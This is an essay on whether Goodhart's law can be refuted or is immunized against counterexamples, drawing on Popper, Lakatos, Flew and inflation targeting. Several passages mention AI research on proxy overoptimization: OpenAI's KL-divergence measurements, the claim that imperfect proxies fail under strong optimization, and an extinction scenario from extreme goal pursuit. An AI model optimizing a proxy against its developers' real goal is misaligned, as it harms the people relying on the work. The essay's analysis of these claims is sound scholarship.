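# Is Goodhart's law immunized against counterexamples?

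## What does Goodhart's law say, and what would contradict it?

In its best-known form, Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark in 1975 about central banks' attempts to control the money supply. Writers on education, business and warfare have since used it to explain why numerical targets go wrong. Some AI researchers use it to support larger conclusions, including a proposal that developers limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI systems.

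Some targets, however, seem to keep working for years. Whether they count against Goodhart's law depends on which version of the law is meant, because several logically different claims share the name.

### A department that counts papers

Suppose the head of a university department wants good research. That is her goal (written G in formulas). The importance of a result can take ten years to show, and colleagues disagree about it even then, so she counts publications, which she can do now. The count is a proxy (written M), a measurable quantity that she uses in place of the goal. It becomes a target when she starts to hire, promote or pay people for raising it.

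The count and the research never match exactly. If both are measured in units of one solid paper's value, the count M equals the research value G plus a discrepancy, or M = G + discrepancy. The discrepancy grows when someone splits one result into three papers, and it shrinks when someone does valuable work that the count misses. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of datasets and software, which earn fewer citations and less reward than their importance deserves. He adds that pressure for top-tier publications gives researchers who want tenure a reason to keep their data private and mine it for further papers. Because the head's own target can change the discrepancy, she can't measure it once and subtract it.

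How much it changes presumably depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high values of the proxy. A head who hires only the most prolific applicant in the country applies much more pressure than one who uses the count to break ties. Language model researchers measure this pressure with the KL divergence, which is how far selection has shifted the distribution of outcomes from what it would otherwise have been, in units called nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the simple case of drawing at random until something falls in an acceptable set. The KL divergence is then the negative natural logarithm of the chance that a single draw is acceptable. A department that considers applicants in random order and takes the first one from the top tenth by publication count therefore applies ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

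For comparison, in OpenAI's early work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats by picking the single best-scoring sample would take a pool of around 60,000 samples. According to the same post, different methods get different results from the same number of nats. "More pressure" therefore means little without a stated scale and method.

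### Four wordings

At a conference in Sydney, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited empirical observation.

This is a claim about a tendency, so it allows exceptions. One department whose publication count still tracks good research after a decade of bonuses does not contradict it. Only a comparison of many cases could, and it would have to show that regularities officials have begun to use for control break down no more often than those they have left alone.

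Goodhart's own evidence was roughly of this kind. Many monetary relationships had broken down by 1975, after an oil shock and a sharp rise in inflation, and he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. But by his own account, each country tended to choose the aggregate whose past relationship with incomes looked most stable. Whichever of several relationships looks most stable probably looks that way partly by luck, so it can be expected to look less stable later. The chosen aggregates might therefore have disappointed more than the others even if no central bank had targeted them, and a fair test would need to correct for this.

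What counts as an exception also depends on which regularities the law covers. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, reads it as a claim about genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data come from. On that reading, a regularity of physics that survives being put to use is not an exception, because the law doesn't cover it.

Most people know the law by a different sentence: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, connect the sentence with examination performance. Strathern's wording omits Goodhart's "tend to". Keith Hoskin's paraphrase, which Manheim quotes, is blunter still: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".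 Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that "statistical regularity" also became "measure", and thinks the original lost a lot as a result.

Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is a universal claim, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Suppose that outside experts rank the department's staff by the quality of their work, without seeing anyone's publication count, once before the bonuses begin and again five years later. If the count matches the experts' ranking as closely the second time as the first, the universal claim is false, no matter how many other departments' counts have become unreliable. The test only requires deciding beforehand how close the match must be for a measure to count as "good". Davies offers some apparent counterexamples, such as a thermostat, which both measures and targets the temperature of a room. Temperature remains a good measure of what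 the thermostat controls.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell, who seems to have had the idea before Goodhart, stated it as a comparison. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a version in which the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it was meant to monitor. A single successful target is therefore hardly evidence against the claim. Even if a department that bases promotion solely on publication count has little padding in that count, a department that ignores the count may have even less.

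If padding did not increase across departments where publications decide none, a tenth, half and all of each promotion, that would be evidence against Campbell. Campbell compared two sets of figures from Chicago, the census and the vote counts. He thought people were right to trust the census more, even though officials guarded the vote counts far more carefully, because jobs and money depended on the vote counts, while the census had long had no bearing on political decisions. This comparison supports his claim, but it is only one case, and elections differ from censuses in many other ways. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

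AI researchers often mean something stronger, that any imperfect proxy fails under enough optimization. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, come close to this claim. They argue that developers can never write down everything they intend, so some discrepancy between the proxy and the goal is inevitable. They consider it a plausible default that continued optimization of the proxy will eventually harm the goal, and they hold that nobody can tell in advance when this will happen. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state a related but more extreme claim, that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme" ends in human extinction, though they take no position on whether it is true.

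A claim of this kind holds that for every imperfect proxy, things go wrong at some level of pressure, but it sets no upper bound on that level. Success at any finite pressure therefore doesn't contradict it. If research is still improving at 2.3 nats, the trouble may start at 5, and if it is still improving at 5, the trouble may start at 50. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) warns that a proxy may show no sign of breaking under weak optimization and still break once the optimization is strong enough. That may well be true, but it also makes the claim very hard to test.

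Contradicting Goodhart's law is hard but not quite impossible, because optimization can reach a limit. A department that hires the applicant with the longest publication list from a pool of twelve cannot select any harder for publications within that pool. If she is also the best researcher of the twelve, an imperfect proxy has identified the best candidate even when optimized as far as the pool allows.

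A guaranteed limit on the discrepancy would also count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from one with a known bound across every option open to the optimizer. Suppose the count never overrates or underrates any applicant by more than the value of two papers. Then, however large the pool, the applicant with the highest count can fall short of the best researcher by at most the value of four papers, two for overrating her and two for underrating the other. The count would be an imperfect proxy that could not fail badly. It is unclear whether anyone ever has such a guarantee for a goal as vague as good research, and an error that looks small on past applicants does not provide one.

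Kovarik and colleagues distinguish their limit claim from what they call a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause harm and how that amount varies with the goal. An ordinary trial could produce evidence against a quantitative version.

### Five things that can happen

We have not yet examined what "fails" and "ceases to be good" mean. Suppose the department begins with 40 papers a year and research worth 30 solid papers, a discrepancy of 10. The head introduces bonuses, and the count climbs to 60 and then to 80. The invented figures below show five courses the research might take, and under which wordings each would be an instance of the law.

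| What happens to the goal | Research at 40, 60 and 80 papers | Goodhart (tendency) | Strathern (universal) | Campbell (comparison) | AI wording (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with the proxy | 30, 50, 70 | No | No | No | Not yet |
| Rises but lags behind | 30, 40, 45 | Only if weakening is collapse | Depends on "good" | Yes, if the gap grows with the stakes | Not yet |
| Stalls | 30, 40, 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Depends on "fails" |
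| Falls below its peak | 30, 40, 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Falls below its starting level | 30, 40, 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |

In the last two rows, raising the proxy eventually lowers the goal, which is what "proxy failure" means below. The turning point is the amount of pressure at which the decline begins. The two rows are separate because they call for different advice. If research ends at 35, it is worse than at its peak but better than before the bonuses, so the head should have stopped earlier. If research ends at 20, she should not have started unless she could count on stopping in time.

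The rows are also easy to confuse in practice. A head who compares only the first year with the last will count the fall from 40 to 35 as a success, because 35 is more than 30. A head who stops at 60 papers cannot tell the lower four rows apart.

Writers differ on which cases the law covers, sometimes within a single text. Manheim and Garrabrant begin with cases in which further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", which would leave out a goal that still improves but lags behind the proxy. They then define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. In the simplest of their four types, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing people with high counts then means choosing partly for talent and partly for luck, so their research is predictably less impressive than their counts. It is still better, on average, than the research of people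 chosen without looking at the count. This is the second row of the table, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental Goodhart effect and say nobody can avoid it.

The essay *Constructing Goodhart* considers the same set-up, a goal plus unrelated noise, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that "there is no Goodhart effect" without much more substantive assumptions. It first requires a result worse than not optimizing at all (the last row), but later uses a weaker standard. In its example, a nail factory makes more and smaller nails because management judges it by the number of nails. The essay treats going past the best trade-off between number and size as the sign of a Goodhart effect (the fourth row), which can happen without leaving the factory worse off than when it began.

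Both texts agree on the mathematics, accepting that selecting on a noisy proxy usually helps but that the gains are smaller than the proxy predicts. They differ on whether to call this Goodhart's law. The name matters because evidence for the second row is easy to find (almost any imperfect measure provides it), while the warnings that people draw from the law are mostly about the last two rows.

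### When a target keeps working

Defenders of Goodhart's law have two replies when someone points to a target that did not go wrong. The "not a proxy" reply is that the target was the goal itself, or part of it, so the law does not apply. For example, they can say that the number of smallpox infections worked as a target because the campaign's goal was to reduce infections. The "not hard enough" reply is that the target would have failed under more optimization pressure. If a department's research kept improving while publications counted for a tenth of each promotion decision, defenders can say that the research would have declined had publications been the only criterion.

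Either reply may be correct in a given case, and forbidding both would be a mistake, because a working thermostat would then refute a claim about monetary policy. But someone who can choose whichever reply fits after seeing the result can dismiss any success. Philosophers of science call this immunization, which means changing a claim or its terms so that an apparent counterexample no longer counts, without making any new prediction. The department head would then learn nothing from the law about whether to pay for papers, because her defenders and critics could both cite it whatever happened. Similarly, every proxy that failed would count as evidence for capping the optimization of AI systems, but proxies that held up would not count against it.

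## When does rescuing a claim from counterexamples empty it of content?

As a young man, the philosopher Karl Popper noticed that followers of Sigmund Freud could explain any behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who jumps in to save it. Psychoanalysts could attribute the first act to repressed desire and the second to the same sort of desire redirected into something admirable. Einstein's general relativity, by contrast, predicted a specific amount by which the sun should bend starlight, which differed from the amount Newton's theory predicted. Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted general relativity.

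Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1935 in German, 1959 in English), he sorts every conceivable report of a single observation into those a theory rules out and those it permits. The reports it rules out are its potential falsifiers, and a theory is falsifiable if it has at least one. A report that a publication count still matched the experts' ranking after five years of bonuses would be a potential falsifier of Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law.

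A theory can be falsifiable without being refuted by the first contrary report. Popper thought that a few stray observations should hardly count against a theory, and that refuting it required an effect other people could reproduce.

### Redefining the counterexample

Popper also saw that a determined defender can save any theory by adding an ad hoc assumption, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter, or doubting the theorist who derived the prediction. He called these moves conventionalist stratagems, after a school of philosophers who regarded the laws of nature as definitions that we choose. He accepted that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form alone whether it is open to refutation, because that depends on how its defenders respond to contrary results. He later wrote that every theory can be "immunized" against criticism, a term he credits to the German philosopher Hans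 Albert, in a passage quoted in Ondráček's lecture slides (2021).

The best-known case of changing a definition comes from the British philosopher Antony Flew. In *Thinking About Thinking* (1975), he imagines a Scottish patriot who reads about a sex offender in the south of England and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads about something worse in Aberdeen and declares that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. The man in Aberdeen refuted the first claim, which was about Scots in the ordinary sense. The second claim can't be wrong, because it counts only people who don't behave like that as true Scots, but for the same reason it gives no information about Scotland. The two claims sound so alike that the patriot may not notice he has given up the first.

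The word "true" is fine in itself. If the offender had moved to Aberdeen from London a month earlier, the patriot could fairly reply that the offender was not a true Scotsman, and a birth certificate could support this.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who taught in Popper's department in London, found the same move in the history of geometry. His *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64) is a classroom dialogue about a formula of Leonhard Euler's. For a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) with V vertices, E edges and F faces, the formula is V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but one pupil proposes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, answers that a polyhedron is a surface, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra. Two triangular pyramids joined along one edge give 3, so Delta adds to his definition that exactly two faces must meet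 at every edge. When a picture frame gives 0, he adds a clause about planes that pass through the hole.

Lakatos calls this monster-barring. At one point the first pupil, exasperated and partly joking, suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would settle the dispute but leave nothing to investigate. Lakatos's footnotes trace many of Delta's arguments to nineteenth-century mathematicians. One of them, Ludwig Schläfli, did reject a star-shaped solid as not a genuine polyhedron because it didn't satisfy the formula. Another, Ernest de Jonquières, devised the clause about planes to exclude the picture frame. Lakatos wonders whether de Jonquières noticed that the clause also excludes some solids without holes.

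### Defences built into a theory

Delta has to invent a new definition each time, but some theories already contain a reply to objections. Boudry (2011) discusses them in a chapter of *Here be Dragons* based on a paper with his fellow philosopher Johan Braeckman. They distinguish immunizing strategies, which are arguments that defenders bring in from outside the theory, from epistemic defence mechanisms, which are part of its structure. Astrologers who keep their predictions vague are using an immunizing strategy, since nothing in astrology requires vagueness. Freud's account of his critics is a defence mechanism because, if everyone has repressed wishes and resists learning about them, psychoanalysis would lead one to expect objections to it.

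Boudry concedes that the line is often hard to draw. For Goodhart's law, where it falls depends on the wording. Strathern's sentence includes no condition about how much pressure people apply, so the "not hard enough" reply adds one. The limit claim that some AI researchers make does not specify how much pressure is enough, so the reply follows from the claim itself, and a defender can give it without being stubborn or dishonest.

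The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected to judging theories by the behaviour of their supporters. In his view, falsifiability is a logical property of a theory, and refusing to accept adverse evidence is a failing of the people who hold it. This distinction seems to hold for Strathern's wording, which is clear enough that evidence could refute it, whatever its defenders do. It helps the limit claim less, because that claim is hard to separate from its defence.

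Defenders can also retreat to a smaller claim. Boudry writes that when Christ did not return in 1873–74, as Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted, they argued that he had come back as an invisible spirit. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a version in which the retreat is temporary, and named it the motte and bailey doctrine. In a medieval castle, the bailey was pleasant land that was hard to defend, and the motte was a mound with a dank but secure stone tower. The owners lived in the bailey, withdrew to the motte when attacked, and returned once the attackers had gone. Similarly, people can make an exciting claim, retreat to a modest one when challenged, and return to the exciting one when the challenge has passed.

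It is easy to build a motte and bailey out of Goodhart's law. The bailey would be the claim that any target eventually does more harm than good, and the motte would be the more defensible claim that selecting on an imperfect measure gains you less than the measure suggests. On the Practical Ethics blog, Shackel says he calls this a doctrine and not a fallacy because it consists of several propositions, which different people can assert. Some adherents may advance the bold claim while relying on others to defend the modest one. Not everyone who defends a modest claim is guilty of this. Manheim and Garrabrant define their mildest effect precisely, and they can't be blamed if someone else cites evidence for it as though it showed that targets do harm.

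### Rescues that worked

Scientists regularly rescue theories from counterexamples, and they are often right to. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where the planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position. The assumption saved Newton's theory, but astronomers could also test it by pointing a telescope at the predicted position, where they might have found nothing.

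Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Astronomers didn't find it. According to Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, they dropped Vulcan mainly because nobody could explain why it should be invisible from Earth. Einstein later accounted for the orbit without it. Proposing Vulcan was about as sound a method as proposing Neptune, even though Vulcan didn't exist.

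Popper came to accept that adjusting a theory's extra assumptions is a normal part of science, as long as the adjustment does more than dodge a refutation. Some critics regard this as a retreat from his original position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Lakatos (1968) argued in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that every theory faces apparent refutations from the start, so we should judge a series of versions instead of a single one. The series is progressive if each version predicts something the previous one did not, and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. His usual example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialized society and explained only afterwards why it happened in Russia.

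Lakatos's account allows some rescues that at first sound just like the Scottish patriot's. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms are built out of hydrogen atoms, so that atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. But chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's defenders could say that the chlorine wasn't really pure, even though it had passed every available purification procedure. They were more or less correct. In the early twentieth century, physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which those procedures could not separate. The physicists sorted the atoms by mass, using a method that worked the same whether or not the result supported Prout.

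Supporters of Copernicus had to wait even longer. If the Earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift against the more distant ones over the year. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts, nobody could detect any shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published in 1543. One answer, similar in form to the "not hard enough" reply, was that the stars were too far away for the instruments of the time. It too was correct, and astronomers measured the shift in 1838. The answer had content all along, because geometry fixes how large the shift must be for a star at any given distance.

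Even monster-barring can leave a claim with content. *Eulerian* began as a label for polyhedra that obey Euler's formula, so the statement that Eulerian polyhedra obey it is a tautology. But *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the label picked out a class worth naming, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. If a solid has a single surface and no face has a hole in it, you can tell whether it belongs to this class without counting anything. It does if every closed loop on its surface that doesn't cross itself cuts the surface in two. A picture frame fails this test because a loop running once round the frame doesn't divide its surface. The theorem now connects a shape with a count, and the two might not have matched. A cruder restriction, to polyhedra without tunnels, would have excluded some that obey the formula. For example, a cube with a square tunnel drilled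 through it has two ring-shaped faces and still obeys the formula, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

"Survival of the fittest", Herbert Spencer's phrase for Darwin's natural selection, has a similar history. If the fittest are by definition the ones that survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive. Biologists avoid this circularity by judging fitness from an organism's traits and surroundings before they count survivors. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell judged how well light and dark peppered moths blended into tree bark, released marked moths of both kinds, and later recaptured what he could. In a sooty wood near Birmingham he recaptured about twice as large a share of the dark moths as of the light ones, and in an unpolluted wood in Dorset the result was reversed. Critics later found faults in his methods, but his results could have counted against the claim that fitter moths survive more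 often, which no result could do if fitness were defined as survival.

Popper was slow to accept this. In his 1974 autobiography he called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" and denied that it was testable. He took this back in a 1977 Cambridge lecture, saying that natural selection could be stated in a way that was far from circular, but that in this form it was not strictly universal. The peacock's tail, for instance, evolved more because peahens preferred it than because of any survival benefit. A testable version of Goodhart's law would probably have exceptions too.

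### When other things are not equal

Most generalizations about people have exceptions, so people who make them usually add or assume the phrase "other things being equal". For example, a higher price reduces sales, other things being equal. If umbrella prices and umbrella sales rise together, an economist can answer that rain increased demand. Lakatos thought that every theory we test contains a hidden clause of this kind, which a defender can blame when a prediction fails. But if "other things" came to include whatever caused the exception, the law would no longer rule out any combination of prices and sales.

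Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a safeguard in *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995). Each exception must be explained by an independent factor, one that also explains something besides the exception. If umbrella sales rise despite a higher price, rain is an acceptable explanation because it also fills gutters and stops cricket matches. A sudden taste for expensive umbrellas is not acceptable if the sales figures are the only evidence for it. Defenders don't have to list every possible exception in advance, which nobody could do for a market or a university.

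John Earman and John Roberts objected in 1999 that this accepts too many claims. Take the supposed law that, other things being equal, spheres conduct electricity. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains both that and its bounciness. The same goes for every other sphere that doesn't conduct, so the supposed law passes, although being round has nothing to do with conducting. Comparing spheres with cubes reveals the problem, since spheres conduct no more often than cubes do.

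Someone who claims that measures become unreliable when they are made targets, other things being equal, must therefore find a cause for each exception, and that cause must have had other observable effects. For example, an audit that kept publication counts accurate might also have exposed false expense claims. They must also show that measures become unreliable more often when they are targets than when they are not.

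### Four tests for a rescue

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any attempt to save a claim from a counterexample.

1. Did its defenders state the criterion before they knew the outcome?
2. Can someone check the criterion without looking at the outcome?
3. Does the rescue predict anything new?
4. Do its defenders apply it equally to cases that seem to confirm the claim?

Popper insisted on the first test, writing that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Taken strictly, this would count against the proposal that Neptune existed, which astronomers made because Uranus had already strayed from its predicted orbit. Boudry argues that there is nothing wrong in itself with deliberately looking for an assumption that rescues a claim, because the assumption may have other consequences that one can test. A reasonable version of the first test would require only that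 the criteria be set before the next case. Flew's patriot may work out what he means by a true Scotsman after reading about the man in Aberdeen, as long as he writes it down before he reads about anyone else.

Writing it down is not enough, though. The pupil's perfect definition of a polyhedron would be empty even if it had been written down a year earlier, because the only way to apply it is to work out V − E + F. Freud had a similar difficulty. He held that healthy people have the same repressed wishes as neurotic ones and differ only in their quantity of libido, or sexual energy. He admitted that nobody could measure the quantity that causes illness, only infer it once the illness had appeared. Goodhart's law would be just as uninformative if optimization pressure counted as "enough" only once a target had failed.

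The third test comes from Popper's rule that an added assumption must make a theory easier to refute. He held that changing a definition creates a new theory, which scientists must test from scratch. He allowed one harmless exception, for blaming a single unrepeatable measurement on error. A defender of Goodhart's law can likewise set aside one department with badly kept records, but not a series of successes.

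It is easy to misjudge whether a rescue predicts anything. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in their direction of motion to explain why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's movement through space. Popper used their hypothesis as his example of a bad rescue and wrote that it had no testable consequences, but he later admitted in a footnote that this was a mistake. A failure on the third test may therefore only mean that nobody has yet thought of the right experiment.

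For the fourth, Boudry retells a story from the magician James Randi about a water diviner who left his failures out of his success rate. The diviner explained that his powers weren't working when he failed, and that he counted only the times when he was divining. He never seems to have asked whether his successes came from his powers or from luck.

The method that explained chlorine's atomic weight also removed an apparent success for Prout's hypothesis. Bromine's atomic weight of almost exactly 80 had seemed to support Prout, but Francis Aston used the same method to show that bromine is also a mixture, of atoms with weights of about 79 and 81. Likewise, someone who excludes successful targets from Goodhart's law as "not really proxies" should be equally ready to exclude some of the failures.

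The second test probably matters most. If people can tell whether a criterion applies only by looking at the outcome, they can't use it to predict anything or apply it even-handedly, however early they announced it. Passing all four tests shows only that the claim could have turned out to be wrong. The rescue can still be false, as Vulcan shows.

### "It is only a maxim"

A defender might answer that this asks too much of what Goodhart himself called a throwaway line. On this view, Goodhart's law is a cautionary rule rather than a scientific law, and counterexamples don't refute it, just as an unloaded gun doesn't refute the rule that you should treat every gun as if it were loaded.

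According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that untestable ideas can play important roles in science, and that some become testable later, as he believed Copernicus's theory had. A maxim can also be useful in practice. A department head who remembers Goodhart's law might ask a colleague to read a sample of the department's papers each year, which takes a few days and could catch padding early. One could test whether heads who do this get better research. A positive result would show that checking is worth the trouble, which could be true even if most targets work well.

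But the gun rule is useful because people who follow it ignore the evidence about any particular gun. They follow it because needless care does little harm and a mistake can kill. Since the rule applies whether or not a gun is loaded, no lawyer could cite it to show that a certain gun was loaded. A general claim is evidence about a particular case only if it makes some outcomes more likely than others, which a maxim compatible with every outcome doesn't do.

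Suppose the head expects bonuses to add research worth 10 solid papers if the publication count remains a good measure, and to destroy the same amount if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that it doesn't. Her expected gain is 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p, so the bonuses are worth paying if p is below one half. The maxim is only a reminder that p is not zero. To persuade her that p is above one half, a defender needs a claim about how often targets fail, or under what conditions, and that claim is open to counterexamples. Anyone who calls the law a maxim when a counterexample turns up, and then uses it to argue that p is high, is relying on the stronger claim again.

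If failure would destroy research worth 1,000 papers instead of 10, the bonuses are worth paying only if p is below about 1%. That makes caution much easier to justify, but she still needs some reason to think p is above 1%, and the maxim doesn't provide one.

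## Is a target that works "not really a proxy"?

Goodhart's law is about proxies, so the "not a proxy" reply is sometimes correct. Suppose a department head wants nothing except a longer list of publications. The publication count is then her goal, so the discrepancy between target and goal is always zero, and bonuses that raise the count can't take her further from what she wants. Her success is therefore not a counterexample to Goodhart's law.

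The reply also fits what Goodhart was talking about, since central banks cared about the money supply only because it seemed to predict incomes and prices. Woolsey (2012), in *Inflation Targeting and Goodhart's Law*, illustrates the difference between a proxy and a goal with interest rates. If a central bank always pushes a certain interest rate back to 4% and traders know it, they will buy or sell as soon as the rate strays, and in the extreme case it will stop moving. The bank has then lost its indicator if it was watching the rate for signs of trouble in the economy, but it has succeeded if it only wanted a rate of 4%.

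People seldom say so precisely what they want, though, which makes the reply easy to abuse. Suppose two departments introduce the same publication bonuses, and both heads say they want good research. In one, outside experts find that the research has improved, and a defender of the law says that in this department publishing *was* good research, so the count was never a proxy. In the other, the staff pad their lists, and the defender cites them as an example of what happens to proxies. The two counts differ only in how things turned out. The defender is using "proxy" to mean a measure that fails when someone targets it, which makes the law true by definition.

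The defender could have avoided this by asking each head, before the bonuses began, whether she would be pleased with ten more papers if none of them was any good. If she says no, the paper count is a proxy, and it remains one however well the bonuses work. If both heads say no, the successful department is a counterexample to Strathern's wording.

### Is inflation a goal or a proxy?

Inflation targets are a harder case, because economists disagree about what central banks are for. In the 1980s many central banks tried to restrain inflation by controlling the money supply, but gave up when the relationship between the two proved unstable. New Zealand adopted a target for inflation itself in 1990, followed by Canada in 1991, the United Kingdom in 1992 and Sweden in 1993. In *Inflation Targets*, King (2024) writes that central banks kept inflation close to target for almost thirty years, until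 the surge of the early 2020s. Mervyn King ran the Bank of England for ten of those years, so he is not a neutral judge, and he acknowledges that views differ on how successful the policy was. Still, if inflation was a proxy, it worked as a target for a long time.

Genberg (2002), in *Inflation Targeting*, asks whether inflation targets will fall victim to Goodhart's law. He argues that an inflation target is not a proxy, because inflation is the final objective of central bank policy, whereas the money supply was an intermediate variable. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks inflation targets have problems, but not the sort Goodhart experienced. CLU CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, a post from a university forecasting centre, calls an explicit inflation target an "antidote to Goodhart's Law".

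All three appeared after inflation targets had been in use for a decade or more. The reply would be circular if economists had started to call inflation the final objective only once it was under control. But they distinguished the final objective from intermediate targets before inflation targeting had succeeded. Goodhart (1992), in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, contrasted using interest rates directly against inflation with aiming at an intermediate target, such as a monetary aggregate or an exchange rate. (He then discussed inflation targets under the heading "The Choice of Intermediate Target", but this looks like loose labelling, since he treats price stability as the primary aim throughout.) King, in *Do inflation targets work?*, a speech from September 1995, when the British target was not quite three years old, said that an inflation target directs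 attention to "the ultimate objective of monetary policy". The premise was therefore on record early, although Genberg did not apply it to Goodhart's law until 2002.

Genberg also predicted trouble with the models that central banks need to hit an inflation target. These models describe how interest rates affect inflation, and they consist of the statistical regularities that Goodhart had in mind. Genberg expected financial innovation and international competition to change those regularities. Central banks that followed a rigid rule would then make mistakes, and both inflation and output would become less stable. He exempted the target from the law but not the models behind it. One could test his claim about the models, and perhaps find it wrong, by comparing central banks that kept a fixed rule with those that revised theirs.

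Inflation is less clearly the goal itself than these writers suggest. King recounts that New Zealand's first agreement described it as one would describe a proxy, saying that inflation of 0 to 2% "will be taken to represent the achievement of price stability". In 1992 Goodhart asked which prices should count. He imagined a country much like Japan at the time, with consumer prices rising by 4% a year while share and property prices collapsed, and wondered what its true rate of inflation was.

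Price stability may be a means to something else. Genberg defines a successful monetary strategy as the one that contributes most to a country's growth and development, so by his standard low inflation matters only as a means to those ends. Pitchford's *Discussion* (1992), a response to Goodhart's conference paper, questioned the consensus that inflation was the "sacrosanct objective" of monetary policy.

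The question had practical consequences after the 2008 financial crisis. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, called flexible inflation targeting "arguably the most successful monetary policy idea in history". Sumner (2012), in *Inflation targeting was always a means, not an end*, answered that economists had wanted stable inflation because they expected it to stabilize total spending, and with it output. By that standard, he wrote, the policy had been a disaster in the United States and Europe. Carney and Sumner judged the same policy against different goals. Sumner's "always" invites the reverse of the usual suspicion, that he called inflation a proxy only once it had failed. Pitchford's doubts show that at least the idea of inflation as a proxy was not new.

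Sumner preferred a target for nominal GDP, which is total spending not adjusted for inflation. In *Goodhart’s Law and NGDP targeting*, he says that Goodhart's law applies to intermediate targets, and counts the law among the strongest arguments for his proposal. The Federal Reserve had not adopted the proposal, so he at least classified the target before seeing how it performed there. Woolsey agrees, and says that the sole goal of monetary policy should be to keep spending on target. But a supporter of inflation targets can make the same argument for inflation. Anyone can exempt a favourite number from Goodhart's law by calling it the goal, so the exemption is no reason to prefer one number to another.

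Reinhart and Reinhart (2018) describe central banks' struggle to raise inflation to their targets as "a few more case studies confirming Goodhart's Law". Goodhart (2006) explored whether the law could help explain inflation in the euro area. If the law doesn't apply to inflation targets that central banks hit, it can't apply to those they miss either. None of these economists claims otherwise, but a reader who accepted both Genberg's exemption and the Reinharts' confirmation would let inflation targets count for the law but never against it.

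### Definitions that don't depend on the result

Manheim and Garrabrant remark that people have interpreted Goodhart's law so widely that its meaning may be ambiguous. The same is true of "proxy". At least three writers have given definitions that someone could apply before a target is introduced.

The philosopher Sven Neth starts from the features of the world that a goal depends on. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes three ways for a measure to differ from the goal:

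- It can depend on only some of the features, as a publication count does when it ignores how significant the papers are.
- It can depend on all of them but combine them wrongly. If a major paper is worth three minor ones, a head who simply adds up major and minor papers has made this mistake.
- It can depend on none of them and merely be correlated with the goal, like the number of office lights still on at nine in the evening.

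To apply this definition, the head needs a list of what she cares about, but she doesn't need to know how the bonuses will turn out. The definition also doesn't make failure part of what "proxy" means, since Neth gives an example of a proxy that can be maximized without any loss to the goal. But nearly every number leaves something out, so a defender of the law who adopts Neth's definition will rarely be able to say that a successful target wasn't a proxy.

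John Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart* proposes a causal test for whether a measure is safe to target. The test uses a diagram with the available choices at one end, the goal at the other, and arrows for everything the choices affect along the way. The measure is safe if every path from the choices to the goal runs through it. In the essay's nail factory, the value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Buying another machine affects value only through the number of nails, so a manager can use the number to decide how many machines to buy. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, so a manager who uses the number to choose a mould will pick a small one.

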